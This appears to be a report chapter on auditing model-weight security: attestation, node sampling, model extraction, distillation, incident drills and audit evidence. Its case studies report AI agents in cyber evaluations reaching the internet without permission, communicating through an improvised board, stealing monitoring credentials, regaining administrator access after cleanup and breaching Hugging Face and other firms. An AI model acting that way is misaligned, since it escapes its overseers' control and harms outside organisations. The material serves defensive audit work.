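The security firm Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords, keys and web addresses to find out what happens to prompts after they leave a customer. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use them, so each use showed that somebody had seen the prompt. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that data from at least three providers had leaked. Thieves took a couple of hundred of the fake keys and tested some within hours. Dragos also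 found resellers that could read and keep prompts through ordinary logging, and providers that appeared to ignore customers' privacy settings.

The results do not show how often this happens at the leading AI developers, since the test also included resellers in an online marketplace. But an auditor can use the same method on one company. If the auditor puts one fake key in a prompt, another in an error log and a third in a support ticket, the key that somebody uses will show which place leaked. If nobody uses any of them, that is only weak evidence of safety, because a careful thief might read the logs without using the keys.

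### Hardware attestation

Confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the people who run the machine. The processor keeps the data encrypted in memory and blocks administrators from reading it while a program is running. Experts ranked it fourth among the most important priorities in the survey by Gekker and colleagues. It relies on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what code is running:

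1. When a node starts, the hardware calculates a digital fingerprint of the software it loads.
2. The developer's key server sends the node a new random number, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint and the number with a key that only genuine hardware should have.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If both are correct, it releases the key that decrypts the weights.

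The auditor can test this by changing one program on a spare node and restarting it. The key server should then refuse to release the key. It should also reject a statement from the previous day, and one from a node that runs an approved but outdated software version with a known flaw.

Attestation identifies the software a node is running but does not establish that it is safe. A node running the vulnerable version of Triton could have produced a valid attestation, and an attacker who took over that program would have been inside the protected area. Attestation would not have stopped Cloudflare's leak either, because the leak occurred within the serving software. It might have helped against the container flaw, because taking over the machine would not automatically have let the attacker read another customer's encrypted memory.

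Physical access weakens the guarantee further. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed in *TEE.fail* (2025) that someone who could open a server could obtain secret keys, including those Intel processors use for attestation, with equipment costing less than $1,000. An attacker with the attestation keys could forge the signed statement. If the invented developer relies on attestation at its cloud host, the auditor also needs evidence about who can enter the building and open the machines.

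### How many nodes to check

Testers rarely have time to examine all 400 serving nodes by hand, so they take a sample. Suppose 20 nodes are misconfigured and the auditor picks 25 at random. The chance that the first node is sound is 380 in 400. If it is, the chance for the second is 379 in 399, and so on. The chance that the sample contains none of the 20 is:

(380 ÷ 400) × (379 ÷ 399) × … × (356 ÷ 376) ≈ 0.27

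If 20 of 400 model-serving nodes are misconfigured, an auditor who checks 25 at random will miss all 20 about 27 per cent of the time. Checking 55 lowers that chance to just below 5 per cent. If all 55 are sound, the auditor has good evidence that fewer than 20 nodes are misconfigured, but not that none are. A sample of 55 would miss a single misconfigured node 86 per cent of the time, and the auditor would have to check 380 nodes to reduce that to 5 per cent. A thief needs only one such node, because every node holds the complete weights. It is better to check the settings of all 400 nodes with a program and use sampling only for tests that require a person.

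The number of bad nodes is an input to the formula, and automated deployment makes 20 less likely. If one process installs the same disk image and settings everywhere, a mistake in them affects all 400 nodes, and the auditor can find it by checking one. Checking another 54 would mostly repeat the same evidence.

If 20 nodes differ from the rest, they probably have something in common. Suppose the nodes stand in 20 racks of 20, and the process skipped one rack. An auditor who checks one node in each rack will find the problem within 20 checks, whereas a random sample of 25 could miss it. Nodes at the cloud host, nodes that missed the last update and nodes recently back from repair are also worth checking separately.

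The auditor first has to confirm that the nodes are identical. Comparing the software fingerprints of all 400 is quick, and attestation makes the fingerprints harder to fake. The auditor should also wait for the full list before choosing which nodes to inspect more closely, so that nobody can prepare those nodes beforehand.

### Copying a model through its answers

Even if all 400 nodes were perfectly configured, someone could try to copy the model by asking it questions. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered one layer from each of two OpenAI models this way for less than $20.

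The attack relied on the last step of the calculation. The model multiplies a list of internal numbers, *h*, by a table of weights, *W*, to give every token in its vocabulary a score:

scores = *W* × *h*

A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while *h* has perhaps a few thousand numbers, so the scores vary in only as many independent dimensions as *h* has numbers. With enough scores, the researchers could work out the size of *h* and recover *W*, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. They found that *h* had 1,024 numbers in OpenAI's Ada model and 2,048 in Babbage. They estimated that recovering *W* for GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000.

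The attack recovered only a small part of each model, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make it harder. If the invented developer's model had a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and 16,000 numbers in *h*, the layer would contain 3.2 billion of its 500 billion parameters, or 0.64 per cent. An auditor can still check whether an ordinary account receives more information about token scores than customers need.

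Copying a model's abilities is a larger commercial threat. A company can do this through "distillation", training its own model on another model's answers without access to the original weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic based the accusation on its own analysis of its traffic. If the figures are right, each account averaged about 670 exchanges, so a limit on individual accounts might not have stopped them. Anthropic responded with software to detect suspicious request patterns and coordination between accounts.

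The developer's limit of 10 megabits per second on the weight store would not help here, because the answers leave through the public API as intended. The audit needs a separate criterion, perhaps that security staff must link a coordinated group of accounts before the group has collected 100,000 answers. Testers could open 200 accounts under different names, spread their questions among them, and record how many answers they received before staff linked the accounts. The figure of 100,000 would be the developer's judgement, since the number of answers needed for a useful imitation depends on the ability being copied and on the model trained on them.

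## Incident-response exercises

A limit on outgoing data only delays a theft, so the hypothetical developer also depends on staff who notice the transfer and have the authority to stop it. An incident-response exercise shows how well they would use the delay.

NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes exercises from tests. A test measures whether a system works, for example by cutting off its power. An exercise simulates an emergency to find out whether the plan is sound and whether the people named in it can carry it out. At the invented developer, measuring how long a key keeps working after someone revokes it would be a test, and finding out whether the night shift knows who may revoke it would be an exercise. An auditor needs both, because fast revocation is of little use if weekend staff are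 afraid to revoke the key.

### Tabletop, functional and unannounced exercises

In a **tabletop exercise**, staff meet for two to eight hours to discuss what they would do in an imagined emergency. A facilitator describes the situation and asks questions while a data collector takes notes. Grance and colleagues recommend a short scenario, because people tend to argue about the details of a long one. They also advise holding separate sessions for managers and operational staff before bringing the two groups together. At the invented developer, a joint session might reveal that the engineers plan to ask a manager before shutting down the public API, while the managers assume the engineers would do it without asking.

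In a **functional exercise**, staff carry out their duties in a simulated environment for several hours or days. The organisers work from a list of events and the expected response to each. They send staff prepared messages, called injects, such as an email from the cloud host saying that it cannot find the backup contract. Colleagues play the cloud host and other outsiders. The expected responses are close to audit criteria, so the auditor should approve the list beforehand and keep a copy. Otherwise the organisers could decide afterwards that they had expected whatever the staff did.

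Players should not see the script. CISA's *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023), part of a package for running tabletop exercises, goes only to the planners. Under NIST's method, however, players still receive an invitation, and those in a functional exercise usually also get a briefing a week or more ahead. Because they know the exercise is coming, its results, like those of an announced penetration test, are poor evidence of how well they detect attacks.

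Like the secret tests of European banks and the American federal agency, an **unannounced exercise** gives staff no warning and carries the risk that they will shut down something important.

| Exercise | Good evidence of | Poor evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Whether the plan covers the situation and staff agree on who decides | How fast anyone would act; whether the tools work |
| Functional | Whether staff can do what the plan requires, and how long each task takes | Whether they would notice an attack without warning |
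| Unannounced | Whether staff notice, and how long they take to contain the attack | Decisions too disruptive to carry out in a drill, such as closing the whole service |

Grance and colleagues recommend training staff first, then holding a tabletop exercise and then a functional one. This order saves money because a functional exercise takes three to six months to prepare, and basic problems, such as staff not having read the plan, can be found earlier at lower cost.

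American federal agencies must exercise or test their incident response at least once a year. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *EP 1110-2-13*, a pamphlet on emergency planning, calls for a tabletop exercise every year and a functional exercise every four years. Four years between functional exercises is too long for an AI developer whose training cluster changes every week.

### A drill at the invented developer

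Suppose the auditor arranges a drill that only two managers know about. At 18:00 on a Friday, a tester starts sending the 1 TB dummy weight file through the main gateway from one of the 400 serving nodes. The gateway limits the transfer to 10 megabits per second, or 4.5 gigabytes an hour.

| Time | Elapsed | Event | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 18:00 | 0 | The tester starts the transfer | 0 |
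| Friday 18:20 | 20 minutes | An alert reaches the engineer on call | 1.5 GB |
| Friday 18:50 | 50 minutes | The engineer takes the transfer for a weekend backup and closes the alert | 4 GB |
| Sunday 09:00 | 39 hours | An analyst notices the total and telephones the head of security | 176 GB |
| Sunday 11:00 | 41 hours | Staff revoke the node's access key, but the transfer continues | 185 GB |
| Sunday 14:00 | 44 hours | Staff block the node's outgoing traffic | 198 GB |

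The developer meets one criterion, since the alert arrived within an hour, but fails the requirement to close the route within a day. By Sunday afternoon, about a fifth of the file has left. That is almost 200 gigabytes, and 100 gigabytes might already be useful to a thief.

More than 38 of the 44 hours passed between the engineer's decision to close the alert and the analyst's phone call. Once somebody recognised the problem, the response took five hours. If the engineer had called the head of security on Friday and the rest had taken just as long, only 26 gigabytes would have left. The developer would therefore gain much more from a rule about closing alerts than from faster tools. Such a rule might require the engineer to find the transfer in the backup schedule, or get a colleague to agree, before closing the alert.

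Revoking the key stopped new connections, but a transfer already under way continued because it did not need the key again. The auditor should therefore record when access ended as well as when staff revoked the key.

**Shutting down the service.** Staff could stop this transfer by isolating one node. If they could not tell which nodes an intruder controlled, they might have to take all 400 offline and cut off every customer. A drill should not go that far, but one of the managers who know about it can ask the staff whether they would shut everything down and who would approve it. The staff then take one rack of 20 nodes out of service and time the work. If a rack takes 15 minutes and the 20 racks must be done one after another, a full shutdown would take five hours, in which the intruder could copy out another 22.5 gigabytes.

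**Preserving evidence.** Restarting a node gets rid of some intruders, but it also erases the node's memory, which may hold the only record of what they ran. It is safer to block the node's traffic, copy the memory and logs, and then restart. At an AI developer, a serving node's memory also holds the decrypted model weights, so an investigator who takes the copy away on a laptop takes the model too. The auditor should check that the copy goes into storage as well protected as the weight store.

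An incident-response exercise should also test how the developer notifies others. With the cloud host's agreement, staff should call its real emergency number, because a colleague playing the host will always answer. Lawyers should draft the reports the developer would owe to public authorities, using only what staff knew at the time.

### Reporting deadlines

The AI laws and codes described earlier set different deadlines for these reports.

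| Rules | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The state |
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of weights; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office |

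A drill can test whether a developer's lawyers apply the right reporting rule. A simulated theft of model weights, for example, would not trigger the 15-day reporting deadline in California's SB 53, because that law covers the copying of weights only once it has caused physical or catastrophic harm. If the developer has signed the EU code of practice, it would still owe the AI Office a report within five days.

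The drill also leaves unclear when the developer learned of the theft. The alert arrived at 18:20 on Friday, but nobody understood it until 09:00 on Sunday. A 72-hour limit would run out on Monday evening if counted from the alert, and on Wednesday morning if counted from when someone understood it. The plan should specify who decides which time counts and require a written reason. The auditor can then compare that decision with the times of the first alert, the first suspicion and the confirmation.

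Reports to an authority may not reach the people an incident has harmed. If an intruder used the hypothetical developer's machines to attack another company, that company would want to know within hours so it could change its passwords. The audit needs a separate criterion for this, such as whether the developer notifies any company whose credentials turn up in the evidence on the day they are found.

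### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The incident was an unplanned test of both companies' detection and response. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, with all times in UTC.

| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using the board |
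| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to an evaluation and advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–5 July | An internal software store failed, and staff found that someone had taken control of it | Staff took it offline, revoked credentials and made repairs; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | OpenAI did not notice |
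| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped them |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 | Staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files it had preserved | The two companies compared evidence and found the connection |
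| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

The 27 June alert is the most useful one for designing a drill. The tool worked and the staff found the right cause, but they did not see the agents' scanning of the network as a reason to stop the evaluation. Nobody at OpenAI began to shut it down for good for another 22 days. The invented developer's engineer made a similar mistake by assuming that a familiar source was harmless.

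Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. One team had seen the message board in May, and the 27 June responders also knew about it, but in early July the leaders of incident response did not know about the board or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI puts it more mildly, accepting that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. A joint tabletop exercise might have exposed this problem if it had covered what an engineer should do on seeing two agents exchange messages.

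All three alerts came on a weekend. They arrived on Saturday 27 June; Sunday 5 July, the day after Independence Day; and Sunday 19 July, shortly after 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Three alerts are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a good reason to hold some drills on weekends.

On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the evaluation. Within three hours of the alert, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Later that afternoon they created an administrator account, which staff deleted about eight hours later. In a drill, the tester should likewise keep working while staff investigate, because pausing after the first alert would hide the harm a slow response can allow.

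### Who noticed, and who told whom

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. But according to the later report, the activity that set off the alert on 19 July took place on OpenAI's own network and played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days before. OpenAI's staff connected the two because they had kept the agents' files, recognised the Hugging Face credentials in them and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

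Responders usually preserve evidence for later investigation, but here the preserved evidence also led OpenAI to contact the victim. The two companies had already been in touch on 17 July without realising that they were investigating the same incident. If the responders had wiped the files to clean up quickly, the companies might have kept investigating separately for much longer.

The clean-up took longer than the disclosure. Agents running on a different model used material left over from the earlier activity to regain administrator rights on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended. Staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down everything running the family of models behind the attack, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more copy. An auditor should therefore check a statement such as "we shut it all down" against a list the responders did not write, such as the record of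 which machines are using power.

Hugging Face noticed the attack with help from language models that sort security alerts. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the last hostile action at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. OpenAI dates the first confirmed disclosure of Hugging Face's internal data to 04:38 on 11 July. The agents therefore had almost 58 hours, mostly over a weekend. In that time, a thief at the invented developer could send out about 259 gigabytes, slightly more than the size of a compact copy of the whole model.

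Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports two problems that could also affect an AI developer. The company has changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that serious alerts did not always do so before. It also tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked them from processing the attackers' commands. Staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days.

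Few planners would have thought to include that refusal in an exercise script. A drill with a harmless dummy file would not reveal it either, because random data does not trigger safeguards. The invented developer should give its responders realistic attack records and test whether their usual tools will process them. An AI company that expects to use its own model for this may find that the model also refuses, or that it is running on servers the intruder controls.

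### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring flags something worrying, and the most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds to an alert, and on clearer rules about who may stop which activities.

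This rule would probably have helped on 27 June if it had covered that alert. The staff knew the scanning was real, so they could not have dismissed it as a false alarm and would have had to pause the evaluation. The rule would have helped less with the engineer at the invented developer, who believed the transfer was a backup. It depends on what counts as proof that an alert is false, so an auditor should ask to see a few examples.

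A drill can test the rule with little effort. The auditor plants a harmless sign of trouble on a Sunday, such as a test agent that tries to open a marked file, and records when somebody receives the alert and when the agent stops. If both steps take their full 30 minutes, the agent runs for an hour after the monitoring flags it.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident and so knew what to look for. An alert does not guarantee a response either, and staff had also received alerts on 27 June and 5 July.

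Outsiders have checked little of OpenAI's account of its response. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to confirm its main findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and Redwood Research, is mostly about why the agents acted as they did. The version on Redwood's site gives the period studied as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Both periods ended before the alert of 19 July, so the public has only OpenAI's word for how well its staff responded that day.

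### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude models reached the internet during evaluations and then got into the real systems of three organisations. The main dates are as follows:

- **April:** the earliest incident took place.
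- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.
- **23 July:** Anthropic began its review, found signs of internet access and suspended all its cyber evaluations the same day.
- **24 July:** it had identified all three incidents, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.
- **27 July:** it notified the organisations. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that two of them had not detected anything and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

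Anthropic suspended the evaluations within a day of starting its search, and within two days it had found every case it has reported. But the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for at least twelve weeks, and a competitor's bad news, rather than an alarm, prompted the search. The response would score very well if measured from 23 July and very badly if measured from April, so an audit report should give both figures.

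A small random sample would probably have missed the incidents. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found the three incidents in six of them. An auditor who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of those six. Finding incidents this rare requires a program to search all the records, and people can then read what it flags.

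In one case, a Claude model published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems in the hour it was available. A team that met OpenAI's new targets of 30 minutes for the notification and 30 for the decision could still have been too late to prevent that. To prevent harm this fast, the developer needs controls that work without anyone making a decision.

OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists a temporary halt in training, stronger security procedures and organisational changes among the consequences. An AI system wrote that summary, so Anthropic's own documents would be better evidence of what changed.

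Both companies say they ran these evaluations without the safeguards on their public products, which they believe would have blocked or flagged the behaviour. They may well be right, but this also means that the least protected systems were running some of the most capable models. Many drills start with an attack on the public service, but the invented developer should hold at least some in its research and evaluation systems, where staff are used to strange behaviour and may be slower to worry about it.

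### What rehearsals miss, and what incidents miss

Staff in an announced exercise know that any odd event is probably part of it. In the real incidents, the odd events had plausible innocent explanations, and the hardest step was to stop believing them. An exercise can imitate this by mixing signs of a simulated attack with harmless events that look similar. Suppose the invented developer's staff receive ten alerts over a month, three from a simulated theft and seven from ordinary backups and software updates. The auditor counts how many of the three they escalate and how often they interrupt legitimate work, because a team that escalates all ten has not shown that it can tell a theft from routine activity.

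Functional exercises also differ from real incidents because the colleagues who play outsiders tend to be far more helpful than real outsiders. In real incidents, Anthropic had trouble reaching one of the organisations its models had broken into, and Hugging Face's suppliers unexpectedly blocked its investigation.

The incidents of 2026, however, give no evidence about some of the decisions that matter most for model weights. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or product availability, so its staff never had to decide whether to close a service that millions of people use. No one reported stolen weights at either company. Currently, only an exercise can show whether a manager would take 400 serving nodes offline at two in the morning because of a single alert.

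Known incidents are also a biased sample, because they leave out whatever nobody has noticed. Anthropic's three cases might still be missing from the list if OpenAI had not published its announcement, and two of the three victims did not know they had been affected. In a drill, the tester knows exactly when the attack began and what was taken, so an attack that the staff miss still counts as a failure. The auditor can also repeat the drill. If the invented developer introduces a stricter rule for closing alerts, a second unannounced transfer a few months later, from another machine and at another hour, would show whether the 44 hours had fallen to five.

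## Weighing the evidence and reporting it

After the tests and drills, the auditor of the invented developer has scan results, notes on successful and failed attacks, hours of interviews and a folder of policies. The auditor must decide how far this material supports the developer's claim that its weights are protected against crime syndicates and dishonest employees. Financial auditors face the same problem, and their standards for evidence carry over well to security.

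### When evidence is good enough

IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish version of ISA 500, requires auditors to obtain sufficient and appropriate evidence. Sufficiency refers to the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness to its quality, meaning how relevant and reliable it is. Auditors need more evidence when the risk is higher and less when the evidence is better, but collecting more may not make up for poor quality. For example, screenshots of correct settings on all 400 serving nodes would provide no evidence about the backup link.

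Relevance depends partly on where the auditor starts. ISA 500 gives the example of a company that may have understated its debts. The auditor looks at later payments and unpaid invoices, because checking the recorded debts would not reveal the missing ones. Similarly, checking every machine in the invented developer's inventory can show that the listed machines are well configured, but not that the list is complete. To find the backup server, the auditor has to start from network traffic or the cloud host's invoices and work back to the inventory.

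For reliability, ISA 500 offers rules of thumb, all with exceptions:

- Evidence from independent outsiders is usually better than the company's own, unless the outsider doesn't know the facts. The cloud host's account manager might sincerely confirm that the backups are encrypted without ever having checked.
- What the auditor sees directly is better than what somebody reports.
- A record made at the time is better than a later recollection.
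- The company's own records are more reliable if it controls them well. A log that an administrator can edit is weak evidence about that administrator.

Interviews alone are usually not enough to show that a control works. Watching staff use the control is better, but it covers only that moment, and people may be more careful when an auditor is in the room. AI models may behave similarly. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an experiment by Transluce in which models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but an auditor testing a model that sorts security alerts should avoid giving it any sign that it is being tested.

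If two pieces of evidence conflict, the auditor has to investigate further to find out why. A refusal to supply information also counts as evidence. The result is still "persuasive rather than conclusive", as ACCA's *Exploring the relevance and reliability of evidence* puts it, because auditors do not test everything.

On 5 August 2026 the IAASB, the international board that writes the standard, released a proposed revision. *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (IAASB, 2026) would tighten the rules for judging relevance and reliability, and is open for comment until 15 December.

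ISA 500 covers financial statements. A companion standard, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, 2022), covers other subjects, which can include security, and distinguishes two levels of confidence. With "reasonable assurance", the auditor states a positive conclusion, such as "the developer met the criterion". With "limited assurance", the auditor does less work and states only whether they found anything to suggest that the developer did not meet it. A limited-assurance report must explain that its assurance is substantially lower, since readers could easily take "we found no problems" to mean "there are no problems".

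### SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates

Many customers will never see a report on the invented developer's weights. They are more likely to receive a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives an opinion on a service's controls, or a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

| Document | What the outside firm judged | What it could show about the weights | What it leaves open |
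|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | The design of the controls, and whether they were in place on one date | On that date, every copy needed a second person's approval | Whether staff followed the rule afterwards |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | The same, and whether the controls worked over a period | The copies that the auditor sampled had a second approver | Routes that need no approval, and systems outside the report |
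| ISO 27001 certificate | Whether the company runs a management system that meets the standard | The company has a process for finding and treating risks to the weights, if they are in scope | Whether the controls it chose would stop a thief |

The Type 2 report is the strongest of the three. It covers a period of 6 to 18 months, according to Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*. It describes the auditor's tests and their results, so a customer can check whether any test involved the weight store. However, a test of approvals would not have revealed the backup link, because nobody needed approval to use it.

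Scope is the main weakness. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) explains that a SOC 2 examination generally covers a system that provides a service, not the whole company. Management can also choose the "carve-out" method, which excludes a supplier's controls. The invented developer could therefore get a clean SOC 2 report that excluded its cloud host's controls. SOC for Cybersecurity, a less common examination, normally covers the whole company, including controls that suppliers carry out, and produces a report for general readers. It would suit a public claim about weights better, though the company may narrow that examination's scope too.

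OpenAI holds an ISO 27001 certificate for the management system behind its API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, and has given customers a SOC 2 report for January to June 2025. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the scope of both frameworks by product. This helps a customer check whether the audited controls protect its own data, but a list of products can't show whether they cover the training clusters, which someone worried about theft of an unreleased model would need to know.

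Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may protect its public API well while leaving its weight storage or training systems comparatively exposed. They note that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

### What a failed attack proves

A successful test attack, such as copying a dummy file, is nearly conclusive evidence that an attack path exists. A failed attack is harder to interpret because the testers may have missed a path. The weight of the result depends on how often they would miss a path that existed.

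Suppose that before the test, the auditor thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a crime syndicate or dishonest employee has a usable path to the weights. Suppose also that the testers have a 70 per cent chance of finding a path if one exists, and that they find nothing.

Imagine 100 developers in this position. Sixty have a path, and the testers find it at 42 of them and miss it at 18. The other 40 have no path, so their tests are clean too. That makes 58 clean tests, of which 18 are wrong:

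18 ÷ (18 + 40) ≈ 31 per cent

The clean test roughly halved the auditor's estimate. A weaker test would have lowered it much less. If the testers would find a path only 30 per cent of the time, they would miss it at 42 of the 60 developers that have one, and a clean result would lower the chance that a path exists only from 60 per cent to 42 ÷ (42 + 40), or 51 per cent.

The table gives the chance that a path remains after a clean test, for other starting estimates and other testers.

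| Chance before the test | Testers find 30% of paths | Testers find 70% | Testers find 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 7% | 1% |
| 60% | 51% | 31% | 7% |
| 90% | 86% | 73% | 31% |

Every figure in the calculation is a judgement. The auditor might base the 60 per cent on how often testers have reached their target at similar companies, but AI developers publish almost no such results. The 70 per cent is easier to check, because the auditor can plant weaknesses and count how many the testers find. Finding seven out of ten would suggest 70 per cent, but with only ten planted weaknesses the true rate could plausibly be from about 35 to 93 per cent. The chance of a remaining path would then be between about 10 and 50 per cent. Planted weaknesses may also be easier to find than real ones.

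Testers who would find most of the attack paths open to criminals may miss most of those open to a state, so a clean test is much weaker evidence of security against OC4 attackers than against criminals.

A second clean test by an equally good team would lower the 31 per cent to 12 per cent, but only if the second team's chance of finding a path did not depend on what the first had missed. This assumption fails when the teams use the same tools, as it does in the two-team estimate of undiscovered flaws.

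A clean test does not lower the estimated risk from paths outside its scope. Suppose the auditor estimates a 40 per cent chance that someone could steal the copy at the cloud host, which the testers were not allowed to attack. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one path existed anywhere was 76 per cent before the test and is still 59 per cent after a clean test of everything else. Even a perfect test of the developer's own systems could not bring it below 40 per cent. Extending the scope to the cloud host may therefore be more useful than hiring better testers for the systems already included.

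An auditor should not put "31 per cent" in a report, because readers would take it for a measurement. The calculation is more useful for deciding how strongly to word the conclusion and for showing the developer why a two-week test cannot support the claim the developer wants to publish.

### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for rating how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels measure the strength of the evidence, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude at a high level of assurance that a company's security is terrible.

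| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The model through an API, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Internal records, samples of logs, interviews across several departments | Problems in systems that nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud |
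| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

The paper recommends that all frontier AI meet at least AAL-1 and that the most advanced developers soon move up to AAL-2. It describes AAL-1 as achievable immediately and gives early to mid-2026 as the expected date for AAL-2. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. To reach the higher levels, the paper recommends piloting them and researching the necessary tools. Governments could require audits when they buy AI systems, settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies,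 and legally protect auditors who act in good faith. Companies, insurers and donors would pay for independent studies of how good the audits are.

The paper gives its cost estimates "with very high uncertainty" and acknowledges that some other fields would not call an AAL-1 assessment an audit. Beyond its two general recommendations, it does not specify which companies need which level.

The lower levels provide limited evidence about weight security. An AAL-1 assessor mostly questions a model through an API and largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. This may reveal a dangerous capability, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a technician can copy the model's weights. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise an AAL-1 audit, the recommended minimum, even if nobody had examined where its weights are stored. An AAL-2 audit can detect basic failures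 of security controls in the areas it samples. AAL-3 is the first level at which the auditor directly verifies all the important parts of the company's security.

A single level of assurance for the whole company can also hide uneven evidence. The invented developer's auditor might have spent weeks attacking the store of model weights and one afternoon reviewing the cloud host's documents. ISAE 3000 allows separate conclusions about separate aspects of a subject, each with its own level of assurance. Giving each claim its own level would be more informative.

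Some of the strongest criticism is that auditors may grow too close to the people they audit. Krywko interviewed critics of Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's plan to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. They were not discussing the AALs, but AAL-3 would also involve years of close contact. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the embedding plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects embedded auditors to befriend the staff they should be criticising. But he also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, so keeping them away from staff would create a different problem.

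Brundage and colleagues partly address this by requiring someone other than the audited company to pay for AAL-3 audits, and by having an oversight body inspect the audits. Rotating individual auditors would help limit friendships with company staff, but it would require more experts, who are scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. If he is right, the higher assurance levels will probably take longer to reach than Brundage and colleagues hoped.

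### A sample finding

A finding should let a reader follow the reasoning from the requirement to the result, and see where it stops. The invented developer's auditor might write up the backup link like this:

| Part | Text of the invented finding |
|---|---|
| Title and severity | The backup link allows fast, unnoticed copying of the weights. Critical. |
| Criterion | No route out of the weight store may carry more than 10 megabits per second, and an attempt to copy a very large file must raise an alert within an hour. |
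| Result | On 9 March a tester sent a 50-gigabyte dummy file over the link at 1 gigabit per second. It took under seven minutes. No alert followed in the next 24 hours. |
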